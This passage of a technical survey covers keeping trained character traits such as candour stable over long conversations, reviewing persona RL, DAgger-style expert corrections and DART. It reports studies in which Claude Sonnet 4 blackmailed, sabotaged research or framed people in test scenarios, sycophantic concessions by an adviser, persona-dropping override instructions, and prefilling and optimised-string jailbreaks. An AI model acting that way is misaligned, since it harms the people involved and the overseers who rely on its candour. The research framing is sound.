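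OSPD also gave its model more training on long conversations. The authored dialogues came largely from a collection based on 771 books, and scenes in books are probably much shorter than 40 turns. Fine-tuning on long conversations written by a skilled author might have provided some of the same benefit. OSPD's training took 18.6 hours, compared with 4.2 for supervised fine-tuning.

The long-conversation scores come from automatic judgement. Human raters compared only five-turn dialogues, preferring OSPD 63% of the time and supervised fine-tuning 19% of the time. Xu and colleagues also don't estimate how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. The difference between 22 points and 5 is probably too large to be chance, but the difference between 12 and 5 could more easily be chance.

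Even the fine-tuned model in this study had learned from whole dialogues. If a lack of multi-turn examples causes drift, a model trained only on single replies could decline by more than 22 points.

### When the reward is consistency

The reinforcement-learning method in that comparison comes from Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted better simulated users, because a model playing a depressed patient, for instance, often becomes cheerful after a few kind words from the therapist. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play patients, students with particular learning styles, and people chatting to get to know each other.

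A larger Llama model judged each reply by itself against the description of the persona. If $P$ is the description, $r_t$ is reply $t$, and the judgement $J(P, r_t)$ is 1 for a consistent reply and 0 for an inconsistent one, the score for $T$ replies is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t).$$

The model held whole conversations, and reinforcement learning made its consistent replies more likely. The table gives average scores for conversations of 10 and 60 messages. The trained model wrote about half of the messages.

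| Role | Messages | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 10 | 0.738 | 0.673 | 0.953 |
| Patient | 60 | 0.571 | 0.523 | 0.877 |
| Student | 10 | 0.848 | 0.760 | 0.990 |
| Student | 60 | 0.829 | 0.817 | 0.990 |
| Chat partner | 10 | 0.488 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Chat partner | 60 | 0.714 | 0.977 | 0.993 |

Supervised fine-tuning did not always cause drift. As a chat partner, the fine-tuned model was as consistent at 60 messages as at 10, and almost as consistent as the model trained with reinforcement learning. As a student, it scored slightly higher in the longer conversations. Its training data included conversations of up to 60 messages, which supports the idea that training on long enough authored conversations can prevent much of the decline.

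Only the simulated patient became less consistent, and chance could easily have produced its drop from 0.673 to 0.523. Each average apparently comes from about ten conversations with widely varying scores, which would make the drop only a little more than one standard error. The gap between the two training methods at 60 messages, 0.523 against 0.877, is more reliable, at nearly three standard errors.

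The examples used to train the patient were also poor. The researchers fine-tuned the model on conversations generated by untrained models, including Llama itself, in which the patients became less consistent as the conversations went on. Supervised fine-tuning would copy that decline. A model can therefore drift because its examples drift, even if its own mistakes don't compound.

The comparison favours reinforcement learning in two ways. It started from the fine-tuned model, so its training came on top of the supervised training, and its reward was the same score that the researchers later used to compare the methods. Xu and colleagues' result is more impressive in this respect, because OSPD outscored reinforcement learning without training directly on a consistency score.

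An average over the whole conversation also understates how far the late replies have drifted. If the scores in Xu and colleagues' study are averages of this kind, a model that scores 82 over the first 10 turns and 60 over all 60 turns must average about 56 over the last 50.

Consistency is also sometimes undesirable. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes. The judge is given one reply without the conversation, so it cannot check whether a patient has a good reason to feel better. Another model rated the trained patients' conversations at only 40% for adaptivity. The café adviser's reward would have to describe candour rather than a fixed opinion. If the owner shows that her first café has become profitable, a candid adviser should say that the loan now looks safer.

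### Learning to sound like a real person

Models can also learn characters from transcripts of real people. In *Point of Order*, researchers fine-tuned three large models to play judges, councillors and school-board members in simulated meetings. They then used a classifier to predict the speaker of each message, compared its accuracy in the first and last tenths of a meeting, and counted a change in either direction as drift.

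On average, accuracy changed by 0.128 when the models had only a prompt and by 0.080 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped most in simulated court hearings, where GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell by about 0.4 with a prompt alone but changed by at most 0.13 after fine-tuning.

The evidence that fine-tuning reduced drift is mixed. Drift fell in 12 of 18 comparisons, but 18 coin tosses would give at least 12 heads about 12% of the time. A second measure, which tested whether a message could plausibly have come from its speaker, showed no clear improvement. Llama's identities were already stable before fine-tuning.

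The study's setup also limited how far errors could spread, because the models received only the latest 1,024 tokens of the meeting, roughly 750 words. An out-of-character message would soon drop out of that history and could then affect later messages only through what others had said in response. When a chatbot reads the whole conversation, its early lapses remain in its input.

### After one reply out of character

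Much character training starts with single replies, but none of these experiments does. Maiya and colleagues come closer, because their first training stage used only one user message at a time. Preference training raised the probability of a teacher's in-character replies relative to the model's ordinary ones.

In the second stage, the model produced its own training data. It wrote 10,000 reflections on its character in response to ten prompts, such as one for a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself. It also generated 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it played both sides with the same persona. The researchers then fine-tuned it on all 12,000 texts.

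In the "Tell me more" test, the untrained model wrote the first reply and the trained model wrote the next. For each of 500 user messages, a classifier judged which of the 11 personas the trained model's reply matched. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines how often it was correct when it assigned a reply to a persona with what proportion of that persona's replies it identified. A perfect score is 1.

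| Model | After preference training on single replies | After the second stage as well |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The F1 score is a rough estimate of the recovery chance $r$ in the two-state model of lapses and recoveries. If the chance of a new lapse is 1% per turn and $r$ is 0.66, the long-run share of lapsed replies is $0.01/(0.01+0.66)$, or about 1.5%. For $r = 0.95$, it is about 1%. At either rate, a user would hardly notice any drift. After single-turn training, these models could therefore return to character fairly well, although none of the examples in that stage showed a recovery.

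But this test covers only one later turn, without pressure from the user, and the first reply came from an ordinary assistant rather than one with the opposite character. The café adviser would face a user who welcomed its concession and wanted another. Recovery may also become harder after several lapses in a row. One of the 11 personas is a candid assistant that tells hard truths, but the table gives only averages across all 11, so it does not show how well that persona recovered.

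The cause of the improvement in the second stage is also unclear. The self-conversations trained the model on longer histories, but there were five times as many reflections, and the model received more training overall. Maiya and colleagues leave the effects of the amount, diversity and source of these texts to later work. The self-conversations came from a model already trained in the persona, so they probably contained few clear lapses. If so, a language model can get better at recovering from lapses without training on many examples of recovery, unlike the simple steering programs in the early imitation-learning experiments.

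In a second test, the researchers tried to make the models drop their personas by adding one of eight instructions to a message, such as to ignore any role-play and respond naturally. Models that had a persona only from a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. The fine-tuned models kept their personas better on average, and the second stage of training improved this further. Training had apparently changed the models' default manner. This is encouraging for long conversations, where prompted personas fade towards that of the ordinary assistant.

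### Carrying over to other situations

Single-turn examples leave out other situations besides long arguments. Researchers have more evidence about one of these, in which a model trained on chat has to act by itself with tools. If a disposition carries over to a situation that different from its training, it might also carry over to later turns of a conversation.

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new replies with extra instructions that encouraged the model to reason about its values, and removed those instructions before training. Training on these replies lowered the rate to about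 3%, and using almost three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

Training on 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma reduced misbehaviour as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the test. The chats had this effect even though they gave the model no tools and no decision of its own to make.

In an automated assessment that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice examples also did better than those trained on scenarios like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed a similar pattern. Its training included scenarios close to the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

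Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice worked well because it explained why some actions were better than others. An author who wants candour to last might therefore have the adviser tell the owner the truth and explain why the owner needs to hear it. The experiment does not prove that the explanations made the difference, since the two sets of examples also differed in subject, form and quality.

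A trained character can depend heavily on cues in the conversation history. In another of their results, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. The researchers think the model then relied less on the character it had learned as Claude and more on what its original training text had taught it about AIs. A long conversation could also remove cues, for instance if the user gives the adviser a nickname and treats it as a business partner.

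A character also has to survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues gave some models documents about Claude's constitution, fine-tuned them on chat and then applied reinforcement learning. These models started out better behaved than a model without this preparation, and they kept their advantage throughout. This shows that character can persist through training, but such a model could still lose its character during a long conversation.

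Training does not always have such wide effects. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on situations like those in the test may not generalise well to others, and in their experiments it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. A developer who writes 5,000 candid replies cannot assume that training on them will affect behaviour as widely as the advice examples did.

None of these experiments tested the effect of conversation length. A model that remains candid on the first turn of an unfamiliar task could still stop being candid by turn 50, when the history contains 49 earlier user messages and any concessions the model made in reply.

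### The missing comparison

To find out whether single-turn examples are enough, researchers would have to teach one disposition from such examples alone, follow it for 50 turns or more, and compare the result with on-policy training on the same amount of data. Each of these papers reports parts of that experiment, but none reports all of it.

| Study | Examples of the character | Longest test | On-policy comparison |
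|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Whole dialogues | 60 turns | Yes, with over four times the training time |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Whole dialogues | 60 messages | Yes, but on top of fine-tuning |
| *Point of Order* | Meeting transcripts | A whole meeting, with a short history | No |
| Maiya and colleagues, first stage | Single replies | One later turn | No |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Advice in chat | Tool-using tasks, not varied by length | No |

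For the café adviser, a developer could fine-tune a model on 2,500 candid single-turn replies and then make three copies. The first copy would train on another 2,500 single-turn replies. The second would train on 2,500 replies that the author wrote at different points in that copy's own conversations, including after its lapses. The third would train on 2,500 replies from multi-turn conversations in which the author wrote everything on the adviser's side. The three sets of replies would need about the same total length, because only the replies' tokens count in the loss.

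All three copies would then argue with the same simulated owners for 60 turns. These owners should differ from the ones used in training, since a model could learn how to handle one particular opponent. Training and testing should use the same prompt, to avoid the mismatch in Xu and colleagues' study. A judge would mark every reply, including those after the first lapse, and people would check a sample from late in the conversations.

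The experiment would not need to be large. If the first copy lapses 12% of the time at turn 50 and the second 6%, about 350 conversations per copy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference from that turn alone. Fewer might be enough if the developer pooled the last ten turns.

If the first copy's lapse rate stayed low and steady, single-turn examples would be enough for candour under this kind of pressure. If its rate rose while the other two copies' rates stayed steady, the model would have needed multi-turn examples, but not examples of its own mistakes. The developer would have good reason to collect corrections to the model's own conversations only if the second copy clearly stayed candid longer than the third.

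## Can an expert correct the model's own conversations?

Researchers have adapted DAgger mainly to coding agents, where it has produced modest gains. No test can check candour or calm the way tests check a repaired program, but the coding experiments show how to combine a student model's histories with an expert's actions, and what can go wrong.

### Letting the expert take over

In the original DAgger, the learner's action usually determines what happens next, even though the expert has supplied a better one. No test can then show whether the expert's action would have led to a working program. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, therefore let the expert finish the task:

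1. Draw a random turn between 0 and 30.
2. Let the student work on the task until that turn.
3. Convert the history to the expert's format and let the expert continue to the end. Nothing in the prompt tells the expert that another model took the earlier steps.
4. Run the program's tests and discard the run if any of them fails.
5. Discard runs that repeat the same command three times in a row or read files 20 or more times in a row.
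6. Train the student on the expert's turns only. The student's own turns stay in the history but don't count towards the loss.

In one run, the student searched for a bug for 29 turns without success. The expert then took over, found the bug and fixed it. Training on expert turns like these teaches the student what to do after a long failed search, a situation that might never come up in a demonstration by the expert alone.

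The student in the main experiment was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the expert. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Both models are old, so the differences between training methods matter more than the scores.

| Further training of the student | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
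| 3,000 expert demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |
| Corrections, with training on the student's turns too | 31.8% |
| Corrections, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The best mixture solved 20 more problems than demonstrations alone, a lead that could be due to chance in a test of this size. Training on the student's turns as well had a much larger effect, removing almost the whole gain. Lauffer and colleagues also trained the student on its own complete runs, keeping only those that passed the tests. This severely reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's performance but hardly affected a smaller model. A run can pass the tests despite bad habits, such as repeatedly reading the same file, and training on it reinforces those habits.

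To measure covariate shift, the researchers converted the students' and the expert's histories to embeddings and calculated the distance between them at each turn. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising, even though the students had learned from the expert's demonstrations. Separate samples of the expert's runs stayed close together, so random variation can't explain the growth. But the distance also includes harmless differences in approach, so it doesn't measure how much of the growth came from errors.

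### Sharing control turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, kept closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, a random draw decided whether the student or a stronger teacher model acted. The teacher also supplied its own action at every turn, and the student trained on that action even when the student had acted. The teacher controlled 100% of turns in the first of five rounds, and its share fell by 20 percentage points a round to a minimum of 60%, so the teacher wrote most of the history the student trained on in every round. The researchers kept the teacher's share high because a weak student working alone often gets stuck early, and corrections to a hopeless attempt teach it little.

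They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs, reinforcement learning, and on-policy distillation, in which the student works alone and learns from the teacher's token probabilities. They also tried a variant in which the student acts up to a random turn and the teacher completes the task. The table gives the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that each model solved.

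| Training method | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Control shared turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The smaller model solved 18 more problems after sharing control than after on-policy distillation, and the larger model solved 17 more. Neither lead is conclusive alone, but chance is a less likely explanation because the two leads agree. Supervised fine-tuning was at a disadvantage because it used only 684 runs. When the amounts of data were matched, the smaller model still solved 26% of a subset of 100 problems after sharing control, compared with at most 20% after supervised fine-tuning.

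Another measurement tests for covariate shift more directly. The researchers let the smaller model work alone and measured how far its token probabilities were from the teacher's on the histories it produced. With supervised fine-tuning, the KL divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 because of training on more demonstrations. With shared control, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

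### How many turns the expert needs

An expert that finishes every task spends much of its time in situations that its own actions created. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tested shorter takeovers in three settings: answering questions with a search engine, finding objects in a simulated household, and working at a command line. In each setting, a student trained on demonstrations acted until a random turn, and then a teacher took over for anywhere from one turn to all the remaining turns.

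Two to five expert turns worked nearly as well as a full takeover. On the search questions, two turns came within 0.1 percentage points of a full takeover's accuracy and cost 14% less. On the command-line tasks, three turns scored 0.6 points lower than a full takeover, give or take about 6 points, and cost 22% less. On the same tasks, three turns scored 7.8 points higher than one, possibly because one turn is too short to show a recovery.

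The study also tested having the teacher continue only the runs that the student had failed. This cut the cost of running the teacher by 30% on the search questions and 42% on the household tasks, and lowered accuracy by 0.5 and 1.4 points, respectively. Dropping the teacher's last turns from those runs recovered most of the lost accuracy. A long continuation often means that the teacher was struggling too, so its last turns may be poor examples.

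### The objection to step-by-step correction

In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that DAgger is a poor fit for agents. It requires the expert to correct each step immediately, although it often becomes clear only later whether a step was right. It also treats the expert's corrections as always right, but a teacher model makes mistakes.

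In Lyu and colleagues' method, SCoRe, the student first works through the whole task. If the answer is wrong, the teacher reads the full attempt and replaces only the earliest wrong step. The student then continues from there, with up to five corrections per task. The researchers keep the attempt only if the student eventually succeeds, which filters out many bad corrections. On eight reasoning tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.1 after training on these attempts, compared with 43.0 after training on the teacher's demonstrations of the same number of tasks. Further reinforcement learning raised the average to 52.3, slightly above the 72-billion-parameter teacher's 51.1.

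SCoRe also trains on the student's own steps, so training on them is not always as harmful as it was in Lauffer and colleagues' experiment. But its finished attempts contain no uncorrected mistakes. With the café adviser, SCoRe would replace the concession at turn 12 and continue from a candid history. The adviser would learn to avoid that concession but would get no practice recovering from one. In the two-state model, SCoRe lowers the chance of a new lapse, $e$, but doesn't directly raise the chance of recovery, $r$.

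### Where character differs from code

Coding experiments use tests to catch the expert's mistakes, but a developer teaching a model candour has to rely on judges, who make mistakes too. The coding experts were also stronger than their students, so their corrections taught skill as well as how to recover from errors. If the expert for candour is the same model with fuller instructions, the student may have less to learn from it.

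A wrong edit also stays in a program until someone reverses it, whereas the adviser can be candid again in its next reply. If it already does so most of the time, corrections will bring little benefit. The clearest evidence on character comes from OSPD, the self-distillation method for fictional characters, but in its comparison OSPD had other advantages besides on-policy practice.

An expert can correct character more easily than an agent's work on tasks, for two reasons. A reader can usually tell at once whether a reply is candid, so the objection that some steps prove wrong only later is weaker here. A conversation can also continue after any reply. An agent that misreads a task may achieve nothing for the next 50 turns, but an adviser that concedes at turn 3 of a 20-turn conversation still produces 17 more replies worth correcting. The expert therefore doesn't need to share control of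 the conversation with the model.

### A procedure for the café adviser

Nobody appears to have tested the following procedure as a whole, though most of its parts come from these studies.

1. Start with the model fine-tuned on 5,000 single-turn examples. Have it hold 500 conversations of 20 turns with simulated users who have flawed plans, and let it write every reply on its side.
2. Have a judge compare each reply with a description of candour and calm and with the facts of the case. The judge flags scolding as well as concessions.
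3. For every flagged reply, ask the expert what it would have written after the same history. Do the same for a few hundred replies chosen at random from the rest.
4. Have a different judge check the expert's replies, and have people check a sample. Discard any that are lapses.
5. Train on the expert's replies, the original examples and the corrections from earlier rounds.
6. Test the new model in fresh conversations, and repeat.

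The expert could be a human author, but *Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes less human work. Its expert was the student model itself, Llama 3.1 70B, with hints that people had written. In each round after the first, people studied the model's attempts and described its typical mistakes. A script or another model found every step with a given mistake, and a program added the matching hint to the end of the prompt, so one hint covered all cases of that mistake. The model then produced a better action, and a copy without the hint learned to match the hinted model's token probabilities.

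In tests on a set of questions that required tools, the model solved 66.1% when given only descriptions of the tools and 96.9% when also given hints for the type of task. After three rounds of feedback, the trained model did better without the hints than the untrained model did with them. For the café adviser, an author might write a hint explaining that the last reply endorsed the loan although no new figures had appeared, and that the next should calmly correct this. An author could write twenty such hints in a day.

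The judge needs a description of the disposition because consistency alone is a poor guide. Abdulhai and colleagues also had a judge list any of a speaker's earlier lines that conflicted with the latest one. This check would catch the adviser's first concession, but it would also flag the candid reply that takes the concession back. Xu and colleagues discarded any dialogue that scored below 70 out of 100 for stability, coherence or style, but a developer who wants to teach recovery should keep such dialogues.

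Training should leave the model's own replies out of the loss. Otherwise the adviser would learn to concede and then apologise, because it would be trained on both. If every correction withdraws an earlier remark, the model may also learn to withdraw whatever it said before, including sound advice that the owner disputes. The random sample of unflagged replies guards against this.

One corrected reply is probably enough in most cases. In perhaps a tenth of them, the expert could continue the conversation for three turns while the simulated owner responds. The owner is likely to object that the adviser has just contradicted itself, and the training data should include an example of how to answer that.

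The developer can stop when the lapse rate in fresh conversations no longer falls by more than chance would explain. If 6% of replies in the last ten turns of 500 conversations are lapses, the standard error is between 0.3 and 1.1 percentage points, depending on how strongly lapses cluster within conversations, so a fall from 6% to 5.5% would not be clear evidence of progress. If the model starts to scold more, or more often refuses to accept good news about the business, the developer has reason to return to an earlier version.

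### What one round costs

Correcting every reply in 500 conversations of 20 turns means writing 10,000 replies. Suppose a user message has 100 tokens, a reply has 200 and the expert's instructions have 1,000. At turn $t$ the expert reads $800 + 300t$ tokens, which adds up to 79,000 per conversation. Over all 500 conversations, the expert reads 39.5 million tokens and writes 2 million.

*A Few Teacher Steps* computes the price of a teacher's work as

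$$C = p_{\text{in}}(N_{\text{in}} - N_{\text{cache}}) + p_{\text{cache}}N_{\text{cache}} + p_{\text{out}}N_{\text{out}},$$

where each $N$ is a number of tokens and each $p$ a price per token. Cached tokens are input that the provider has already processed in an earlier call. They typically cost about a tenth as much as other input, while output costs four to five times as much. With factors of 0.1 and 5, all 10,000 corrections cost as much as 17 million ordinary input tokens.

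This estimate of the cost of correcting only flagged replies uses the two-state model with $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.05$, which gives about 740 lapses in 10,000 replies. A judge that catches 90% of lapses and wrongly flags 3% of good replies would flag 944 replies. The table uses assumed prices of 5 dollars per million input tokens and 50 dollars per hour, and an assumed time of 4 minutes for a person to read the history and write a reply.

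| | Every reply | Flagged replies only |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 10,000 | 944 |
| Lapses among them | 740 | 666 |
| Model as expert, including the judge | 85 dollars | 46 dollars |
| Human authors, working time | 667 hours | 63 hours |
| Human authors, wages | 33,300 dollars | 3,150 dollars |

Flagging saves 600 hours of work if the expert is a person but only about 40 dollars if it is a model, so a developer using a model might as well have it correct every reply. Correcting every reply also keeps the training data closer to the mix of histories in the student's own conversations, as DAgger's guarantee requires. People can then make better use of their time by writing hints and checking samples. Simulating the users would add about 60 dollars at the same prices, whichever replies the expert corrects.

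Training on these corrections takes more computation than training on ordinary conversations, because each correction has its own history. The history at turn 14 contains the model's reply from turn 13, not the expert's. Processing every history separately would take 31.5 million tokens for the 10,000 examples, compared with 3 million for the conversations themselves. Changhao Li and colleagues avoided much of this repetition by packing together examples that share a history.

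### The simulated user

The simulated user is the weakest part of the procedure, because it determines which situations the expert can correct. If the simulated owner stops arguing by turn 5 in 90% of conversations, at most 50 of the 500 will still contain an argument at turn 20.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves two bounds that separate the effect of the model's replies from that of the user's. The turns run from 0 to $H-1$, where $H$ is the horizon, and the reward for each turn lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. $J$ is the expected total reward.

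The bound on policy shift compares the trained model $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi'$, such as the author of recorded conversations. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the distance between their probabilities for the next reply at turn $i$, averaged over the reference policy's histories. The distance adds up the absolute differences over all possible replies, so it is 0 for identical policies and 2 for policies that never give the same reply. Then

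$$|J(\pi') - J(\pi)| \le R_{\max}\left[H\varepsilon_0 + (H-1)\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_{H-1}\right].$$

If the two distributions of histories differ by $\Delta_i$ at turn $i$, they differ by at most $\Delta_i + \varepsilon_i$ at the next turn. A difference at turn $i$ can therefore affect that turn and every later one, $H-i$ turns in total, so $\varepsilon_i$ has weight $H-i$. This extends the familiar quadratic bound to policies that vary their replies.

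The bound on simulator shift keeps the model fixed and changes the user. Let $\delta_i$ be the distance between the real and the simulated user's probabilities for the next message, averaged over real conversations. The same argument gives

$$|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max}\left[H\delta_0 + (H-1)\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_{H-1}\right].$$

Training on the model's own conversations addresses the policy shift but not the simulator shift. In a 20-turn conversation, a difference between simulated and real users' responses to the first reply counts 20 times as much as one at the last turn. Both proofs assume that conversations begin the same way, so the developer should take opening messages from real use where possible.

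These upper bounds are loose. For $H = 20$, the weights add up to 210. Suppose we record only whether the owner argues or accepts, and that real owners argue 70% of the time and simulated ones 69%. The distance is then 0.02 at every turn, and with $R_{\max} = 1$ the bound allows a difference of 4.2 lapses in 20 replies. If simulated owners argue only 50% of the time, the bound is 84, which is uninformative because 20 replies can differ by at most 20 lapses. If we recorded exact wordings instead, the distance would be close to 2, since two people rarely write the same message. The theorems also do not account for recovery, so they do not show that differences grow quadratically, contrary to what Wang and colleagues' summary suggests.

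They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model by reinforcement learning on two tasks, each with up to seven rounds of conversation. In one, the model helped a user edit a document and was scored on how closely the result matched a reference text. In the other, it tutored a student in mathematics. The simulated user was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, either prompted only or fine-tuned on conversations.

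| Training | Editing score | Correct answers in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| On recorded conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| With a prompted simulated user | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| With a fine-tuned simulated user | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Practice with the prompted user made the model worse at editing than it was before any training. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to simulated users that accept flawed work or give away the answer. Fine-tuning the simulated user fixed this problem, but the model's editing score was only 0.8 points higher than with recorded conversations, a difference within the variation between runs.

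Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their simulated user on conversations in which a larger Qwen model played the user, and the same model played the user in the final test. The experiment therefore shows that practice should resemble the test. They present the fine-tuned user as closer to real people, but the experiment can't show that either simulated user resembles a person.

A bad simulated user may do less harm when an expert supplies the replies than in reinforcement learning, where a model can earn rewards by exploiting a user who is easily satisfied. In the café adviser procedure, a gullible simulated owner leaves gaps in the training data, but the model is still trained on the expert's candid replies.

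Real users tend to complain more than simulated ones. *PersonaForge* (2026) searched conversations with AI agents for phrases people typically use to point out errors, and found that users did so in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions. It reports that simulators instead default to long, overly cooperative messages. Xu and colleagues' simulated partner was cooperative by design, since its main instruction was to be curious and friendly.

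Each simulated owner should therefore have a private brief with her finances, her reasons for wanting the loan and the evidence that would change her mind. Most owners should keep arguing in short messages. Some should accept the warning and move on, and others should present figures showing that the loan is safe, so that the model doesn't learn to oppose every plan. Fine-tuning the simulator on real arguments would help if the developer has permission to use them. In the final tests, a different model should play some of the owners and people should play the others.

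### When the expert is wrong

An expert model that reads a history full of concessions may concede too. When Menon and colleagues gave models the history of another model that had drifted from its goal, several of them kept drifting. In the coding experiments, failed tests would expose many such errors. For the café adviser, the developer can measure the problem in advance by planting concessions in 200 histories and counting how often the expert concedes.

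If the expert lapses in 10% of its replies, and a judge catches 90% of lapses and wrongly rejects 3% of good replies, lapses would make up about 1% of the remaining training data. That holds only if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the expert's. If the expert and the judge are copies of the same model, both might accept a graceful concession that should count as a lapse.

The prompt can also make lapses less likely. The developer can tell the expert that a model in training wrote the earlier replies and that some may be wrong, which Lauffer and colleagues did not do. The developer can also show the conversation as a transcript for review, so that the concessions don't appear as the expert's own words. Deleting the concessions from the expert's copy would be a mistake, because the expert would then write a candid reply that ignored what the owner had just been told, and the student would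 learn to contradict itself without explanation.

Human experts may disagree about whether the model should openly retract a lapse or simply return to the facts. A model trained on both kinds of recovery will use each some of the time, which is harmless if the developer accepts both as candid. Disagreement about whether a reply was a lapse is more serious, because the experts' corrections then train the model to do opposite things.

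None of these studies measures how often authors disagree in this way. A developer could measure this before the first round by having two authors independently judge and answer the same 200 histories. If they disagree on 20% of the verdicts, the description of candour needs more work before the developer pays for 10,000 corrections.

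## What helps without correcting the model's own conversations?

An author can write the model's mistakes instead of waiting for the model to make them. For example, the author can take a candid conversation with the café owner, replace the adviser's reply at turn 12 with a concession, have the owner welcome it, and then write what the adviser should say at turn 13. Authored conversations without lapses cover the multi-turn format and the user's pressure, but not the third source of covariate shift, the model's own bad replies. An *authored recovery* like this one covers those too, without the developer having to run the model.

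### Why the lapse must not count in training

As with corrections to the model's own conversations, the developer *masks* the lapse, keeping it in the model's input but out of the loss, so the model doesn't learn to concede. In the two-state model, if unmasked training raised the chance of recovery $r$ to 0.5 but also raised the chance of a new lapse $e$ from 1% to 5%, the long-run share of lapsed replies would be 9%, compared with 2% if $e$ had stayed at 1%.

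If $e$ stays at 1%, raising $r$ from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts the long-run share from about 17% to 2%. The share depends only on the ratio of $e$ to $r$, so a developer who worked on prevention alone would have to cut $e$ tenfold, to 0.1%, for the same result. But a model that already recovers well gains little from a higher $r$. The measured persistence of sycophancy implies an $r$ of roughly 0.78, and raising that to 0.95 would lower the share only from 1.3% to 1.0%.

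### Disturbing the expert

The idea comes from robotics. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) added random disturbances to an expert's controls during demonstrations. The disturbances pushed the robot off course and the expert had to bring it back, so the recordings included recoveries. The robot learned the expert's intended controls, without the disturbances, which has the same effect as masking.

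Let $J_{\text{demo}}$ be the learner's total error on the disturbed demonstrations and $J_{\text{own}}$ its total error on runs that it controls itself, with an error between 0 and 1 at each of $T$ steps. If $P_{\text{demo}}$ and $P_{\text{own}}$ are the distributions of whole runs in the two cases, then

$$|J_{\text{own}} - J_{\text{demo}}| \le T\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{own}} \,\|\, P_{\text{demo}})}.$$

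If an undisturbed expert always acts the same way, the KL divergence is infinite as soon as the learner does anything the expert wouldn't. Disturbances can make the divergence finite, and they work best when they resemble the learner's own errors. With $T = 50$ and a divergence of 0.02, the two totals differ by at most 5.

When each action is a separate choice, the best rate of disturbance under this theory is the learner's own error rate. A model that lapses on 1% of authored histories would need planted lapses in 1% of turns, which is 1,000 lapses across 5,000 conversations of 20 turns each. However, this rule assumes that errors are independent. Random planting at 1% will rarely put two lapses in a row, so if the model's lapses come in long runs, the author should also plant several in succession.

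In the main human test, four people taught a robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle. The robot succeeded in 79% of attempts after demonstrations with disturbances and 49% after ordinary behavior cloning. With stronger disturbances it succeeded in 72%, perhaps because they made the task too hard for the demonstrators. In simulated walking tasks, DART did as well as DAgger, but disturbances of equal size in every direction worked poorly. Laskey and colleagues also note that disturbances don't help if the learner can match the expert perfectly and has enough data.

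### Turning back in the middle of a reply

Safety researchers have used planted lapses within a single reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If a harmful answer has already begun, the model often continues it. Single-turn examples of character leave a similar gap because they cover only the first reply in a conversation.

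Each *safety recovery example* consists of a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal. Only the refusal counts in the loss. In half of the examples $k$ is 0, so the model is also trained to refuse from the start, and in the rest $k$ is between 1 and 100. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 of these examples, along with harmless requests and the model's original answers to them.

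When the reply began with 40 planted tokens of a harmful answer, the original model produced harmful content in 57.0% of cases and the retrained one in 4.5%. The retrained model was also more resistant to attacks that planted nothing in the reply. One of these, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, succeeded in 36.5% of cases against the original model and 18.4% against the retrained one. On ordinary requests, retraining lowered the model's win rate against an older model from 51.8% to 49.5%.

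Qi and colleagues note that people are unlikely to write examples that switch from harmful instructions to a refusal, because such text isn't coherent. An example in which a chatbot returns to candour is easier to write, since people do take back advice.

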